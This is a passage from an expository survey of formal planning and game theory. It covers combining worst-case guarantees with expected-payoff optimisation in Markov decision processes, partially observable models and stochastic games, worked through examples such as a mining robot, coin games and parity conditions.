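The player may still need a lot of memory. In another family of games, a steady loop gives 2 over two steps, and a risky one gives X + 5 or −X with equal probability. Their expected averages per step are 1 and 5/4. To get an expected average above 1 while staying above a threshold of 0, the player must keep returning to the risky loop and make up for its losses. For X = 1,000, the player has to count 501 steady loops to repair one loss. The memory therefore grows with the weights, as it did with the commuter's time limit, and Bruyère and colleagues prove that pseudo-polynomial memory is always enough.

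### A running sum with no upper limit

So far the player has used finite memory, as the definition of the problem requires. In the game with the 9 and −1 payoffs, this keeps the expected average below 2, because a finite-memory player must take the steady loop some fixed fraction of the time. A player who can count without limit reaches 2 exactly by making the rounds longer and longer. In round i, they take the risky loop i times. If the round's average is below 1/4, they then take the steady loop i times, which raises it to at least 1/4 even if every risky loop has lost. The chance of repair falls so fast from round to round that, with probability 1, only finitely many repairs ever occur. The player therefore averages 2 with probability 1 and never less than 1/4. (It would not be enough to check that each round's sum is positive. Ever longer rounds that each gained only 1 would have an average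 tending to 0, which is not above the threshold.)

That improvement is small, since finite memory already comes as close to 2 as desired. In a second example from Bruyère and colleagues, the difference is large. The threshold is −3/2, and the player has two options:

- Take a two-step gamble that pays 0 and then 4 with probability 9/10 or −4 with probability 1/10. Its expected average is 1.6, but if it always lost, the average would be −2.
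- Leave for a state that pays −1 at every step, with no way back.

The gamble forms a losing end component, so every safe finite-memory player leaves it eventually with probability 1. Their expected average is then −1.

With unlimited memory, the player can keep a running sum. They gamble once, continue while the sum is positive, and leave when it is not. This is safe because the average is at least 0 if the sum stays positive forever, and −1 if the player leaves.

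The player leaves after the first gamble with probability 0.1. Otherwise they are one win ahead, and the gambler's ruin formula gives a probability of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 that they ever lose that lead. The total probability of leaving is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1/5. With probability 4/5, the player stays forever and averages 1.6, so the expected average is 0.8 × 1.6 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.08.

Bruyère and colleagues give the probability of leaving as 1/9. That would be right if the player left only after falling behind, but under their rule the player leaves as soon as they draw level. They count the average of a player who stays as only 0, so their lower bound is −1/9. The corrected bound is −1/5. Both are well above −1, so their conclusion stands.

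A more patient player, who leaves only when losses outnumber wins by m, does better still. The probability of leaving is 1/9ᵐ, and the expected average is 1.31 for m = 1, 1.57 for m = 2 and 1.596 for m = 3. No safe strategy reaches 1.6, because the player must leave at some point if every gamble loses, and any finite run of losses has a positive probability. The beyond worst-case problem can therefore be solved for every ν below 1.6 with infinite memory, but only for ν below −1 with finite memory.

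The gap comes from the upper limit on what a finite-memory player can count. Suppose the player can record a lead of at most ten wins. However far ahead they really are, a bad enough run of gambles takes the count from ten to zero, and over an infinite play such a run occurs with probability 1. But starting from a count of ten, the player makes about 4.9 billion gambles on average before leaving. Until then they earn about 1.6 per step, which doesn't affect the long-run average. For a machine with a limited working life, the practical difference between finite and infinite memory is therefore much smaller than the formal gap.

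### Several payoffs, or a threshold met with probability 1

Bruyère and colleagues left open how hard the problem is when infinite memory is allowed. Clemente and Raskin (2015), in *Multidimensional beyond worst-case and almost-sure problems for mean-payoff objectives*, showed that it is still in both NP and coNP. They also showed that with several payoffs, each with its own thresholds, the problem is coNP-complete for both finite and infinite memory, which makes it as hard as any problem whose "no" answers have short proofs. If only one payoff has a worst-case threshold, the problem is again in both NP and coNP, however many payoffs have expected-value thresholds.

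Their example is a machine that handles an endless series of tasks of two equally likely kinds. In its economical mode, a task takes 30 or 60 units of time, depending on its kind, and 2 or 4 units of energy. In its fast mode, a task takes 2 or 8 units of time and 10 or 20 of energy. Changing mode takes extra time and energy. The controller must keep the average time per task at or below 24, whatever tasks arrive, and should use as little energy as possible on average.

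The economical mode alone uses 3 units of energy per task on average, but it takes 60 units of time per task if every task is of the slow kind. Clemente and Raskin alternate one task in the economical mode with three in the fast mode. This takes at most 24 units of time per task and uses 14 units of energy on average.

Staying in each mode for longer makes the effect of switching on the average negligible and lowers the energy to about 11.3. Any fixed schedule must still allow for every task being slow. A controller that adds up the actual times can instead plan for the usual mix and stay in the fast mode for longer when too many slow tasks have arrived. This lowers the energy to about 9.3 and is the combined strategy again, with time as the payoff to be corrected.

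Clemente and Raskin also relax the guarantee, requiring the average to exceed the worst-case threshold only with probability 1. This version can be solved in polynomial time, even with several payoffs, and finite memory is enough. In the game with the threshold of −3/2, the player can now gamble forever, which gives an average of 1.6 with probability 1 and needs no memory.

If the model is right, the relaxation allows only failures with probability zero. It is unsuitable when an opponent may depart from the model, because someone who could choose the result of each gamble would limit the same player to −2.

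### Averages over bounded windows

A guarantee on the long-run average allows bad stretches of any finite length. Under the combined strategy with nine risky loops per round, a player can lose nine times in a row, and the sum counted from the first loss then takes 26 steps to return to 0. Longer rounds raise the expected average but also allow longer stretches of losses.

Gaba studies a stricter payoff, the window mean payoff, which limits such stretches. For a window of ℓ steps and a threshold λ, the average measured from every position after some point in the play must reach λ within ℓ steps. The fixed version specifies ℓ as part of the problem, while the bounded version only requires that some such ℓ exist for each play. Gaba requires the payoff to meet a lower threshold α surely and a higher threshold β almost surely or limit-surely.

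In one of Gaba's examples, the window is two steps and the thresholds are α = 1 and β = 5. The player starts in a state with a loop that meets the lower threshold. They can also try to reach a better state, where a loop meets the higher threshold. A failed attempt returns them to the start, and its two steps average less than 1.

To reach the better state with probability 1, the player must keep trying until they succeed. But if every attempt fails, the play contains infinitely many windows that miss the lower threshold, which breaks the sure requirement. The player must therefore give up after some number of attempts and stay in the first loop. As with the coin that must not be tossed forever, the player can meet one requirement surely and the other limit-surely, but not one surely and the other almost surely.

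With an ordinary long-run average, the player would never have to give up. They could space their attempts further and further apart, say after 10, 100 and 1,000 turns of the first loop. With infinitely many attempts they would succeed with probability 1, and even if every attempt failed, the average would still approach that of the first loop. The window payoff rules this out because even a rare failed attempt leaves a window below the threshold.

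Gaba's algorithm for the sure and almost-sure combination finds the places where a player can afford to keep trying:

1. Keep only the states from which the lower threshold can hold surely. Among these, start with the set from which the higher threshold can also hold surely.
2. Find the chance moves that may lead into this set but need not.
3. Add the states from which the player can face such moves again and again with probability 1, while every window meets the lower threshold in time.
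4. Add the states from which the player can surely reach the enlarged set, and repeat from step 2 until nothing changes.

For a fixed window, the algorithm's running time is polynomial in ℓ and the size of the rest of the input. The bounded version is in both NP and coNP. The same bounds apply to the limit-sure combination, so by this measure neither combination is harder than a single window requirement.

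Combining the two requirements does increase the memory needed. With a fixed window, a player needs at most ℓ memory states to meet either requirement alone. To meet one surely and the other almost surely, the player can need up to about ℓ memory states for each state in the game. For the limit-sure combination, the player also has to count attempts to reach the better region. If reaching it takes a series of lucky moves, the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with the number of states in the game.

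## A mining robot that cannot see which ore it faces

The commuter always knew where they were and how long they had been travelling, but a robot often can't tell what situation it is in, because its sensors can give the same reading in two situations that call for different actions. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the decision-maker sees an observation that several states may share, rather than the state itself. The actions and observations so far determine a belief, which assigns a probability to each state.

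Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues (2017), in *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs*, applied the strongly risk-averse rule to this model. In their guaranteed payoff optimisation problem, every outcome must have a payoff of at least a threshold t, and the expected payoff must be within a chosen margin ε of the best that any strategy that meets this guarantee can achieve. The payoff is a discounted sum of rewards, where a reward received after k steps is multiplied by γᵏ and the discount factor γ is a fixed number below 1.

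Their example is a mining robot. The ore in front of it is of type 1 with probability 0.9 and of type 2 with probability 0.1, and the two look the same. The robot has four actions, each taking one step:

- The type-1 mode extracts type-1 ore, but ends in permanent failure if the ore is of type 2.
- The type-2 mode does the reverse.
- The general mode is harmless to both types. It extracts the ore with probability 0.6 and otherwise changes nothing.
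- The sensor identifies the type without error, after which the robot can use the right mode.

Extracting the ore yields a reward of 100 one step later, failure yields no reward, and the discount factor γ is 1/2. Extraction is therefore worth 50 if it succeeds on the first action, 25 on the second, and 12.5 on the third.

### What each threshold costs

The type-1 mode has the highest expected payoff, 0.9 × 50 = 45, but one time in ten its payoff is 0. Using the sensor immediately guarantees a payoff of 25, because the robot then extracts the ore with its second action.

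Between these two lies a family of strategies that try the general mode up to n times and then use the sensor. If every attempt fails, the payoff is 25/2ⁿ, which is the worst case. For the expected payoff Vₙ, the first attempt either succeeds and pays 50, or leaves the robot with the same problem, one attempt fewer and everything worth half as much:

Vₙ = 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × ½ × Vₙ₋₁ = 30 + Vₙ₋₁/5

Starting from V₀ = 25, this gives 35, 37, 37.4 and, in general, 37.5 − 12.5/5ⁿ. The best strategy for each threshold follows:

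| Threshold | Best safe strategy | Expected payoff | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Type-1 mode at once | 45 | 0 |
| Above 1.5625, up to 3.125 | Three general attempts, then sensor | 37.4 | 3.125 |
| Above 3.125, up to 6.25 | Two general attempts, then sensor | 37 | 6.25 |
| Above 6.25, up to 12.5 | One general attempt, then sensor | 35 | 12.5 |
| Above 12.5, up to 25 | Sensor at once | 25 | 25 |

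Thresholds between 0 and 1.5625 allow four or more attempts, which brings the expected payoff closer to 37.5 without reaching it. No strategy guarantees more than 25.

Any positive threshold, even a millionth, rules out the type-1 mode and lowers the robot's expected payoff by at least 7.5. As in the coin game, better odds would not make the gamble safe, because the threshold applies to every outcome.

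Using the general mode until it works gives an average payoff of exactly 37.5, but it is unsafe for every positive threshold because the payoff after n failures is at most 50/2ⁿ. With discounting, if a run's payoff ends up below the threshold, there is a finite step after which it could no longer have reached it. Sure and almost-sure guarantees therefore coincide, as they do for the objective "never enter a bad state".

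### Why the belief is not enough

In an ordinary POMDP, where only the expected payoff matters, some optimal strategy chooses its actions based on the belief alone, so the decision-maker does not need to remember anything else.

That fails once there is a threshold. For t = 5, the best strategy is to try the general mode twice and then use the sensor. A failed attempt is equally likely with either type of ore, so the belief stays at 0.9 and 0.1. But the robot must try again after the first failure and switch to the sensor after the second.

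The difference is in how much payoff the robot still has to secure. Chatterjee and colleagues define this remainder, for a history h of k steps, as

rem(h) = (t − lowest discounted payoff so far on any path that fits h) / γᵏ

The division expresses the shortfall in terms of rewards discounted from the current step. If γ = 1/2 and the robot has received no reward, the remainder doubles at each step, so a threshold of 5 becomes 10 after one failure and 20 after two. After a reward r, the new remainder is (rem(h) − r)/γ.

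The test for an action compares this remainder with what the robot can still guarantee. Let B be the set of states the robot could be in, and F(B) the highest payoff it can guarantee from there. An action a is allowed after h if, for every state s in B and every observation that could follow,

r(s, a) + γ · F(B′) ≥ rem(h)

where B′ is the set of possible states after that observation. In the robot's case, F is 25 while the type is unknown and 50 once the sensor has identified it. The general mode may leave the robot where it was, so it guarantees ½ × 25 = 12.5. The sensor guarantees ½ × 50 = 25, and the type-1 and type-2 modes guarantee 0. With remainders of 5 and 10, both the general mode and the sensor pass the test. With a remainder of 20, only the sensor does.

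Chatterjee and colleagues prove that a strategy is safe exactly when it takes only allowed actions after every history. Deleting unsafe moves therefore works here, as it did for the commuter. It failed for long-run averages because a player could make up any finite loss later. Under discounting, later rewards count for less and less, so the robot loses options by delaying, just as the commuter lost them as time passed. The robot can choose the best safe action if it knows only its belief and its remainder.

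### The guarantee depends only on what is possible

The function F takes only a set of states as input, because their probabilities do not affect the worst case. Two beliefs that assign positive probability to the same states therefore have the same guaranteed payoff.

Updating such a set takes no arithmetic. After an action and an observation, the new set contains every state that the action could have led to from some state in the old set and that fits the observation. If rewards are observable, meaning that an action pays the same in all states that look alike, F is the only solution of a system with one equation for each set:

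F(B) = max over actions a of the min over observations o of [ r(B, a) + γ · F(B′) ]

This is the equation for a two-player game in which the robot chooses the action and an opponent chooses the observation. One way to solve it is to start with 0 for every set and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until nothing changes:

| What the robot knows | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
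| Ore extracted, payment due | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Type identified | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Type unknown | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Failed or finished | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, so the method can take exponential time. Chatterjee and colleagues show that no method can avoid this in general, because deciding whether a threshold can be guaranteed is complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Individual models can be far easier to solve. In the robot's model, only six of the 127 non-empty sets of its seven states can arise.

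A designer can also stop the calculation early. If no reward is negative, each round's values never exceed the true ones, so the test may reject some safe actions but never accepts an unsafe one. The designer can guarantee the threshold as soon as the value for the starting set reaches it. If some rewards are negative, the designer can add a constant to every reward to remove the negative values and raise the threshold to match.

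Because the guarantee ignores probabilities, even a rare sensor error can lower it. Suppose the mining robot's sensor misreads the ore one time in a million. Both ore types then remain possible after every reading, so the mode that suits the reading could end in failure. The general mode could still fail every time. The highest payoff the robot can guarantee therefore drops from 25 to 0.

### When the robot cannot see its rewards

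If the robot can observe its rewards, it always knows how much it has earned. Otherwise, one history may fit many paths with different payoffs. The least it could have earned so far is then not enough to describe its situation, because a state in which it has earned little may have better prospects than one in which it has earned a lot.

Chatterjee and colleagues show that computing the guaranteed payoff is then at least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem. That problem is to decide, given a discount factor, a finite list of numbers and a target, whether some infinite sequence of numbers from the list has a discounted sum exactly equal to the target. No known method decides every case, though some cases are easy. For example, with a factor of 1/3 and the numbers 0 and 1, no sequence reaches 3/4, because a sequence that starts with 0 adds up to at most 1/2 and one that starts with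 1 adds up to at least 1. Boker and Henzinger solve the version with finite sequences in *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2025, first published with Jan Otop in 2015) and connect the infinite version to open questions in several areas of mathematics.

Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026) report in *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* that the infinite version of the target discounted-sum problem was still open in September 2026. They list guaranteed payoff optimisation in POMDPs among the problems that are at least as hard. They solve a probabilistic counterpart by computing the probability that a random sequence from a finite Markov chain (a random process without decisions) hits the target exactly. This does not answer the original question, because a sequence that hits the target can exist even if a random one does so with probability zero.

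When the robot cannot observe its rewards, a designer can still use a lower estimate of F to test which actions are allowed. Every outcome then meets the threshold, but the test may also rule out some safe actions and so reduce the robot's expected payoff.

Chatterjee and colleagues aim to come within ε of the best expected payoff because finding the exact optimum was still an open problem in 2017, even for ordinary MDPs, where the decision-maker sees everything. The commuter's method relied on a finite list of elapsed times. Remainders also form a finite list when γ is 1/2 and the threshold and rewards are whole numbers, because every remainder is then a whole number and only a limited range matters. But when γ is 2/3, each step multiplies the remainder by 3/2, which can keep producing new fractions forever.

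### Searching among the allowed actions

To find a good strategy in a large model, Chatterjee and colleagues adapted partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), which David Silver and Joel Veness introduced in 2010. POMCP plans one action at a time rather than computing a complete strategy in advance. Before each action, it simulates many possible continuations and builds a tree whose nodes are histories. Each node records how often the simulations have visited it and the average payoff that followed. The search favours actions with high average payoffs but still tries those with few visits. Beyond the edge of the tree, it chooses actions by a simple rule, such as picking at random. The robot then takes the action with the highest estimated payoff, receives a real observation and starts the next search from there.

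The adapted version, G-POMCP, also stores the set of possible states and the remainder at each node. It selects only allowed actions, whether real or simulated. The method computes F in advance for every set that can arise, and the search then uses F to check each action.

The separation matters because POMCP only approximates the belief with a collection of sampled states, called particles, and a small collection can miss an unlikely state. If ten particles represent the mining robot's belief, the probability that all ten are of type 1 is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A planner that checked safety using only those particles would classify the type-1 mode as harmless. G-POMCP updates the set of possible states separately, by the exact rule described above, so type 2 stays in the set even if no particle is of type 2.

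A poor belief can therefore make G-POMCP choose a worse action, but only from among the allowed ones. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if some strategy can guarantee the threshold, every play G-POMCP produces reaches it, however inaccurate the belief. The expected payoff approaches the best safe value as the simulations become longer and more numerous, assuming the belief is exact. Both results assume that the model's list of possible events is correct.

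### The 2017 experiments

Chatterjee and colleagues published these results in February 2017, with tests on the mining robot and two standard benchmarks. In RockSample, a rover on a grid decides which rocks to sample, using an imprecise sensor to judge their quality. In Hallway, a robot that is unsure of its position moves through a grid with walls and traps. In some versions the traps cause permanent damage, and in others they spin the robot around, making its position less certain.

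They report running times on a six-core computer for three models, each with a planning horizon of 1,000 steps. The smallest has the same dimensions as the mining robot's model.

| Model | States | Actions | Observations | Preprocessing | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 7 | 4 | 6 | under 0.001 s | under 0.009 s |
| Hallway | 2,039 | 3 | 18 | 2.02 s | 1.308 s |
| RockSample | 10,207 | 7 | 168 | 184 s | 0.816 s |

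Preprocessing for RockSample takes three minutes, which is modest because it happens only once. Each decision takes about a second, which would suit a slow rover better than a car.

The best payoffs for the mining robot are known exactly, so they can be used to check the search. G-POMCP averaged about 44.7 at a threshold of 0, where the exact value is 45. It averaged around 36 for thresholds from 1 to 12, where the exact values are between 35 and 37.48, and 25 for thresholds above 12.5, where the exact value is also 25.

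The average payoff in RockSample also dropped in a step. It stayed near 15.7 for thresholds from 0 to 6, then fell 28% to 11.3 above 6.5. A designer could therefore raise the guarantee from 0 to 6 without measurably lowering the average. In Hallway with spinning traps, the average fell steadily, from about 7,137 at a threshold of 0 to about 6,161 at 5,150, a loss of 14%. The Hallway averages are less precise because they use as few as 20 runs per threshold, compared with at least 100 for RockSample and 1,000 for the mining robot.

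### Later planners with hard guarantees

Later work has mostly replaced the payoff threshold with other requirements. The closest example is *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2022), which requires a robot to reach a goal with probability 1 at the lowest expected cost, without ever draining a battery that it can recharge only at certain places. For each set of possible states and each action, the method computes the lowest battery level at which the action is still safe. The battery level plays the same role as the remainder, and the robot must be able to read it, just as the mining robot must see its rewards. The resulting table serves as a shield, a precomputed rule that lists the actions after which safety can still be guaranteed, and POMCP searches among those actions. The table needs one number per set and action however large the battery is,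 whereas the commuter's method would need a copy of every state for each battery level.

Other planners protect the robot from dangerous states and have handled much larger models. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, divide a model into parts, compute a shield for each and combine the shields. On a version of RockSample with 1.2 million states, ordinary POMCP entered dangerous states an average of 1.9 times per run and earned 1,008. Two of their methods could handle this model, and the better one entered no dangerous states but earned only 540. However, Sheng and colleagues check safety against the particles. For one form of their method, they acknowledge that an approximate belief might overlook an unsafe state. They use a large number of particles to make this unlikely, whereas G-POMCP rules it out. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional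 Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, also combine shields from smaller parts, for robots that are still learning.

Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, go back to G-POMCP's approach of storing the exact set of possible states at each node of the search tree. They want a robot to maximize its probability of completing a task stated in temporal logic, such as "reach A and never enter B". They look for sets of states where a single strategy succeeds with probability 1 from every state in the set. If the belief gives such a set a probability of 0.8, that strategy succeeds with probability at least 0.8.

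The mining robot shows why one strategy has to work for the whole set. Each type of ore has a mode that is certain to extract it, but neither mode is certain to work when the type is unknown. If the robot had to choose a mode without using the sensor, adding the two probabilities together would give a success probability of 1, but the type-1 mode succeeds with probability 0.9.

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the method handled models with over 40,000 states, but the probabilities it achieved were often low. On RockSample, the robot had to sample a good rock and then leave without touching a bad one. Its probability of success was at least 0.453 on a 4 × 4 grid and at least 0.180 on a 7 × 7 grid. These bounds don't limit how bad the outcome can be when the robot fails.

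Imperfect sensors reduced the mining robot's guarantee to nothing, and they have led researchers to consider weaker guarantees. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) estimates a sensor's error rates from a limited set of labelled examples and allows only actions that keep the probability of staying safe above a stated level. This guarantee covers a finite number of steps and holds with high probability over the examples. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) had already relaxed the original problem in a similar way, by requiring the payoff to reach the threshold only with a stated probability.

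*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) takes a still softer approach, judging each action by its average cost over the worst fraction of the belief. An unlikely but costly state then gets more weight than its probability, but it does not automatically rule out an action. If type-2 ore had a probability of 0.001 and the planner averaged over the worst tenth of the belief, type 2 would make up only 1% of that tenth.

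## A gamble that can be retried, with an opponent and chance in one game

The mining robot faced only chance. In the commuter example, the opponent and chance were two ways of describing the same trains and traffic. In a full stochastic game, such as the coin game with a dealer, the player faces both an opponent and chance. A safe strategy must meet the sure requirement whatever the opponent does and whatever the random outcomes are. Its value is the probability of success (or the expected payoff) that it guarantees against every opponent strategy.

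Yamauchi and Tei illustrate the difficulty with a small game. At the start, the player can stay put or try for a goal. After each try, the opponent either lets the player through or makes them toss a fair coin. Heads leads to the goal and tails leads back to the start. The player wants the highest possible probability of reaching the goal, but no outcome may involve trying forever.

If the opponent always demands the coin, this becomes the earlier game, where tosses are free but must surely end. A strategy that allows up to N tries succeeds with probability 1 − 1/2ᴺ, so the best value is 1, but no safe strategy attains it, even with unlimited memory.

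Now suppose that the opponent always lets the player through. A single try reaches the goal, so the value is still 1, but now the player attains it. The two opponent strategies are equally good for the opponent in terms of value, but only the one with the coin keeps the player just short of that value. Always letting the player through also makes more of the player's strategies safe. For example, "keep trying until you reach the goal" could go on forever with the coin, but takes only one try without it.

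### Requirements on a whole play

"Do not keep trying forever" is a logical requirement, which a play either meets or breaks, and many engineering requirements have this form. In *Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis*, Almagor, Kupferman and Velner (2016) consider circuits that must behave correctly on every input and, subject to that, should use as little power as possible on average.

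The simplest requirements are "never do this", "keep returning to that" (a Büchi condition) and "do this only finitely often" (a coBüchi condition). A parity condition can combine them. It gives each state a whole number, its priority, and a play meets the condition if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Take a printer with four states:

| State | Priority |
|---|---|
| Idle | 0 |
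| Job waiting | 1 |
| Printing | 2 |
| Jammed | 3 |

If jobs keep arriving and the printer keeps printing, the highest recurring priority is 2 and the play meets the condition. If a job waits forever, the highest is 1 and the play breaks it. Ten jams do no harm, but jams that never stop coming make the highest recurring priority 3. (To express "never", a modeller can send the play from the forbidden state to a dead end with an odd priority.)

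A Streett condition is a list of pairs, each requiring that if one kind of event happens infinitely often, another does too. With two users, one pair could require that if Ann's jobs keep arriving, they keep getting printed, and the other could require the same for Ben's. If both keep sending jobs and only Ann's are printed, the play violates Ben's pair. Any parity condition can be written as a Streett condition with one pair for each odd priority, requiring that if that priority occurs infinitely often, a higher even priority does too. In the printer example, if waiting keeps recurring, printing must too, and jams must eventually stop because no even priority is higher than theirs.

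These conditions, like a long-run average, do not depend on any finite beginning of the play. But the combined strategy for long-run averages, which makes up for losses and then goes back to gambling, may fail here. If every round includes a jam, no amount of printing between jams will meet the condition. The retry game has the same problem, because infinitely many tries break the requirement however rare they are.

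### A low average cost under a logical requirement

Almagor and colleagues were the first to minimise an expected long-run cost in an MDP while a parity condition holds surely. In their example, waiting costs 1 per step, but the player must surely keep returning to a good state. They have two ways to do so:

- An attempt reaches a good state half the time. That visit costs 10, and the player can then go back to waiting.
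- A permanent exit leads to a state that meets the requirement but costs 10 at every step.

A player with finite memory must take the exit after some fixed number n of failures in a row. Otherwise, if every attempt failed, they would repeat the same behaviour forever and never reach a good state. Each series of attempts therefore ends in the exit with probability at least 1/2ⁿ. Because the player must keep starting new series forever, they eventually take the exit with probability 1, and the expected cost is 10.

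A player with unlimited memory can allow more attempts in each successive series, such as 11 in the first, 12 in the second, 13 in the third and so on, and wait longer and longer between series. The probability of ever taking the exit is then at most 1/2¹¹ + 1/2¹² + … = 1/1,024. If they never take it, the average cost tends to 1. The expected cost is therefore at most 1 + 9/1,024, or about 1.009, and allowing more attempts from the start brings it closer to 1. As in the retry game, no safe strategy achieves exactly 1.

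Almagor and colleagues show how to compute the best limit for each kind of player. Both problems are in NP and coNP, like the worst-case problem for long-run averages. The method first removes every state from which the player cannot surely satisfy the parity condition. For unlimited memory, it then assigns each end component with an even highest priority the lowest expected cost the player can achieve there. For finite memory, a component counts only if the player can stay in it, reach an even priority above all its odd ones with probability 1, and still satisfy the parity condition on outcomes that never reach that even priority. The waiting component in the example fails this test, because endless failures would leave the player without a good state.

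If the requirement only has to hold with probability 1, the gap disappears. The player can wait a thousand steps, try the gamble until it succeeds, and start again. This strategy needs finite memory, and its average cost is little more than 1. The general problem also becomes solvable in polynomial time.

### When memory raises the probability from zero to one

*Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Berthon, Randour and Raskin, 2017) replaced the expected cost with a second parity condition. The first condition must hold surely, and the second must hold with a probability of at least, or more than, a given threshold.

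In one example, the player starts at a hub and can toss a fair coin or take a detour. Heads leads to a good state, while tails and the detour both lead back to the hub. On every possible play, the player must visit the good state or the detour infinitely often. The player should also, with probability 1, take the detour only finitely often.

A player with finite memory must take the detour after at most n tails in a row, for some fixed n. Each new series of tosses then leads to the detour with probability at least 1/2ⁿ, so with probability 1 the player takes it infinitely often and the second condition fails.

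With infinite memory, the player can toss up to i times in round i and take the detour only if all i tosses are tails. Every outcome still visits the good state or the detour in each round, so the first condition holds surely. The expected number of detours over the infinite play is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the number of detours is finite with probability 1, and the second condition holds with probability 1 instead of 0. The player has about a 29% chance of never taking the detour, and after the tenth round the chance of another detour is less than one in a thousand.

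The result changes again if the detour is a one-way exit, after which the first condition holds but the second fails. The player can still start with long series and make them longer, which keeps the chance of ever leaving as small as they like, but not zero. The three coin games compare as follows:

| Game | Success probability with finite memory | With infinite memory |
|---|---|---|
| One head is enough; giving up is final | Any value below 1 | Any value below 1 |
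| Heads needed again and again; giving up is temporary | 0 | 1 |
| Heads needed again and again; giving up is final | 0 | Any value below 1 |

Infinite memory makes the difference when the player needs a fresh success again and again and has a fallback that the second condition tolerates only finitely often. If the second condition is only to reach a target, Berthon and colleagues prove that finite memory is always enough. The player can pursue the target for a fixed number of steps and then switch to a strategy for the sure condition. (When the required probability is exactly the highest possible, the construction is more delicate, but the memory is still finite.)

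As with long-run averages, the gap matters less for a real machine. A controller that allows 50 tosses per round and plays a million rounds per second would take its first detour after about 36 years on average.

Berthon and colleagues' algorithm distinguishes the last two games in the table by their end components. In an "ultra-good" component, the player can meet the sure condition without leaving, while also meeting the second condition with probability 1. The hub with the temporary detour is ultra-good. In a "very-good" component, the player may have to leave to meet the sure condition, so they can meet the second condition only with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The hub with the one-way exit is very-good but not ultra-good.

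To decide whether the player can succeed with probability more than c, the algorithm computes the highest probability of reaching a very-good component. If the question is "at least c" and that highest probability equals c, even a tiny loss of probability would leave the player below c. The algorithm then checks whether the player can reach the ultra-good components with probability c while keeping the sure condition. Every version of the problem is in NP and coNP, as are ordinary parity games.

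Gaba outlines two sequels that widen the range of requirements. Berthon, Guha and Raskin (2020) studied Boolean combinations of conditions that must hold surely, almost surely, with positive probability or on at least one outcome. A player may then need both randomisation and infinite memory. Berthon, Katoen and Winkler (2024) combined one sure parity condition with several targets, each of which must be reached with its own minimum probability.

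### Adding an opponent

Chatterjee and Piterman extended the problem in 2018 from MDPs to games with both an opponent and chance. The player must meet one parity condition surely and another with probability 1, whatever the opponent does. They proved that deciding whether the player can do this is coNP-complete, for both finite-memory and infinite-memory strategies.

The problem is in coNP because the opponent needs no memory. If the player cannot win, some memoryless opponent strategy defeats every player strategy. Fixing that strategy leaves an MDP, and a short proof can show that the player loses it. Making two parity conditions hold surely against an opponent is already coNP-hard in a game with no chance moves, so the hardness does not come from chance.

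For finite-memory strategies, Chatterjee and Piterman replace chance with choices by the two players. Suppose the second condition is to keep visiting a good state. Whenever the play reaches a chance state that is not good, the opponent either chooses the result and gives the player credit for visiting a good state, or lets the player choose the result without credit. Chance can produce any sequence of bad results, so the sure condition must hold under all of them, but the probability is zero that a good result stays possible forever and never occurs. A similar construction with more options handles other parity conditions.

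They also treat the case where the second condition need only hold with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The player first tries for a fixed number of steps to reach the region where it is possible to meet the sure condition and also meet the second with probability 1. If that fails, the player switches to a strategy that meets the sure condition. This is the retry game on a larger scale, and the complexity is the same.

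The proof gave no practical method for unlimited memory. An opponent with 50 states and two moves in each has about 10¹⁵ memoryless strategies, and the algorithm had to go through them. It also did not construct a winning strategy for the player. In January 2026, Doyen and Guha published a recursive algorithm that constructs one. The player follows a strategy that meets both conditions with probability 1, but occasionally switches to one that meets the first condition on every outcome. Unbounded counters make the switches so rare that infinitely many harmful switches have probability zero.

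The algorithm still takes exponential time in the worst case, but the problem is in NP and coNP if the number of priorities in either condition is fixed, and can be solved in polynomial time if both are fixed. Doyen and Guha also show that the player needs no memory if the sure condition is coBüchi, and only finite memory if the almost-sure condition is Büchi. The player needs infinite memory in the hub with the detour because its sure condition is Büchi and its almost-sure condition is coBüchi.

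The exact probabilities play no part here, because they don't affect what can hold surely or with probability 1. They do matter for a target probability such as 0.9, a case Doyen and Guha left open for games.

### Meeting a target, attaining the best value, computing it

In November 2026, Yamauchi and Tei answered part of that question. They restrict the player to finite memory and no randomisation, while the opponent may use the whole history. With infinite memory the best value can be different, as the hub shows. Both conditions are Streett conditions, one of which must hold surely while the player maximises the probability of the other. The paper separates three questions:

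| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Can the player guarantee more than, or at least, a given probability q? | coNP-complete |
| Can the player attain the best value, when nobody has said what it is? | Pᴺᴾ-complete |
| What is the best value, as an exact fraction? | FPᴺᴾ-complete |

Pᴺᴾ is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it can query a solver for NP problems and use each answer to choose the next query. FPᴺᴾ is the corresponding class for problems whose answer is a number or string instead of yes or no.

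When q is given, a "no" answer has a short proof, consisting mainly of a memoryless opponent strategy and an upper bound on the player's chances in each state, which a checker can verify move by move. Not every opponent strategy works. In the retry game, the player cannot guarantee probability 1. An opponent who always demands the coin proves this, but one who always lets the player through does not, although the value is 1 against both. Yamauchi and Tei prove that a suitable memoryless opponent strategy always exists. Against it, the player has the same best value as in the original game and can attain that value only if they can in the original game. This holds even when the player may use strategies that become safe only once the opponent's moves are fixed.

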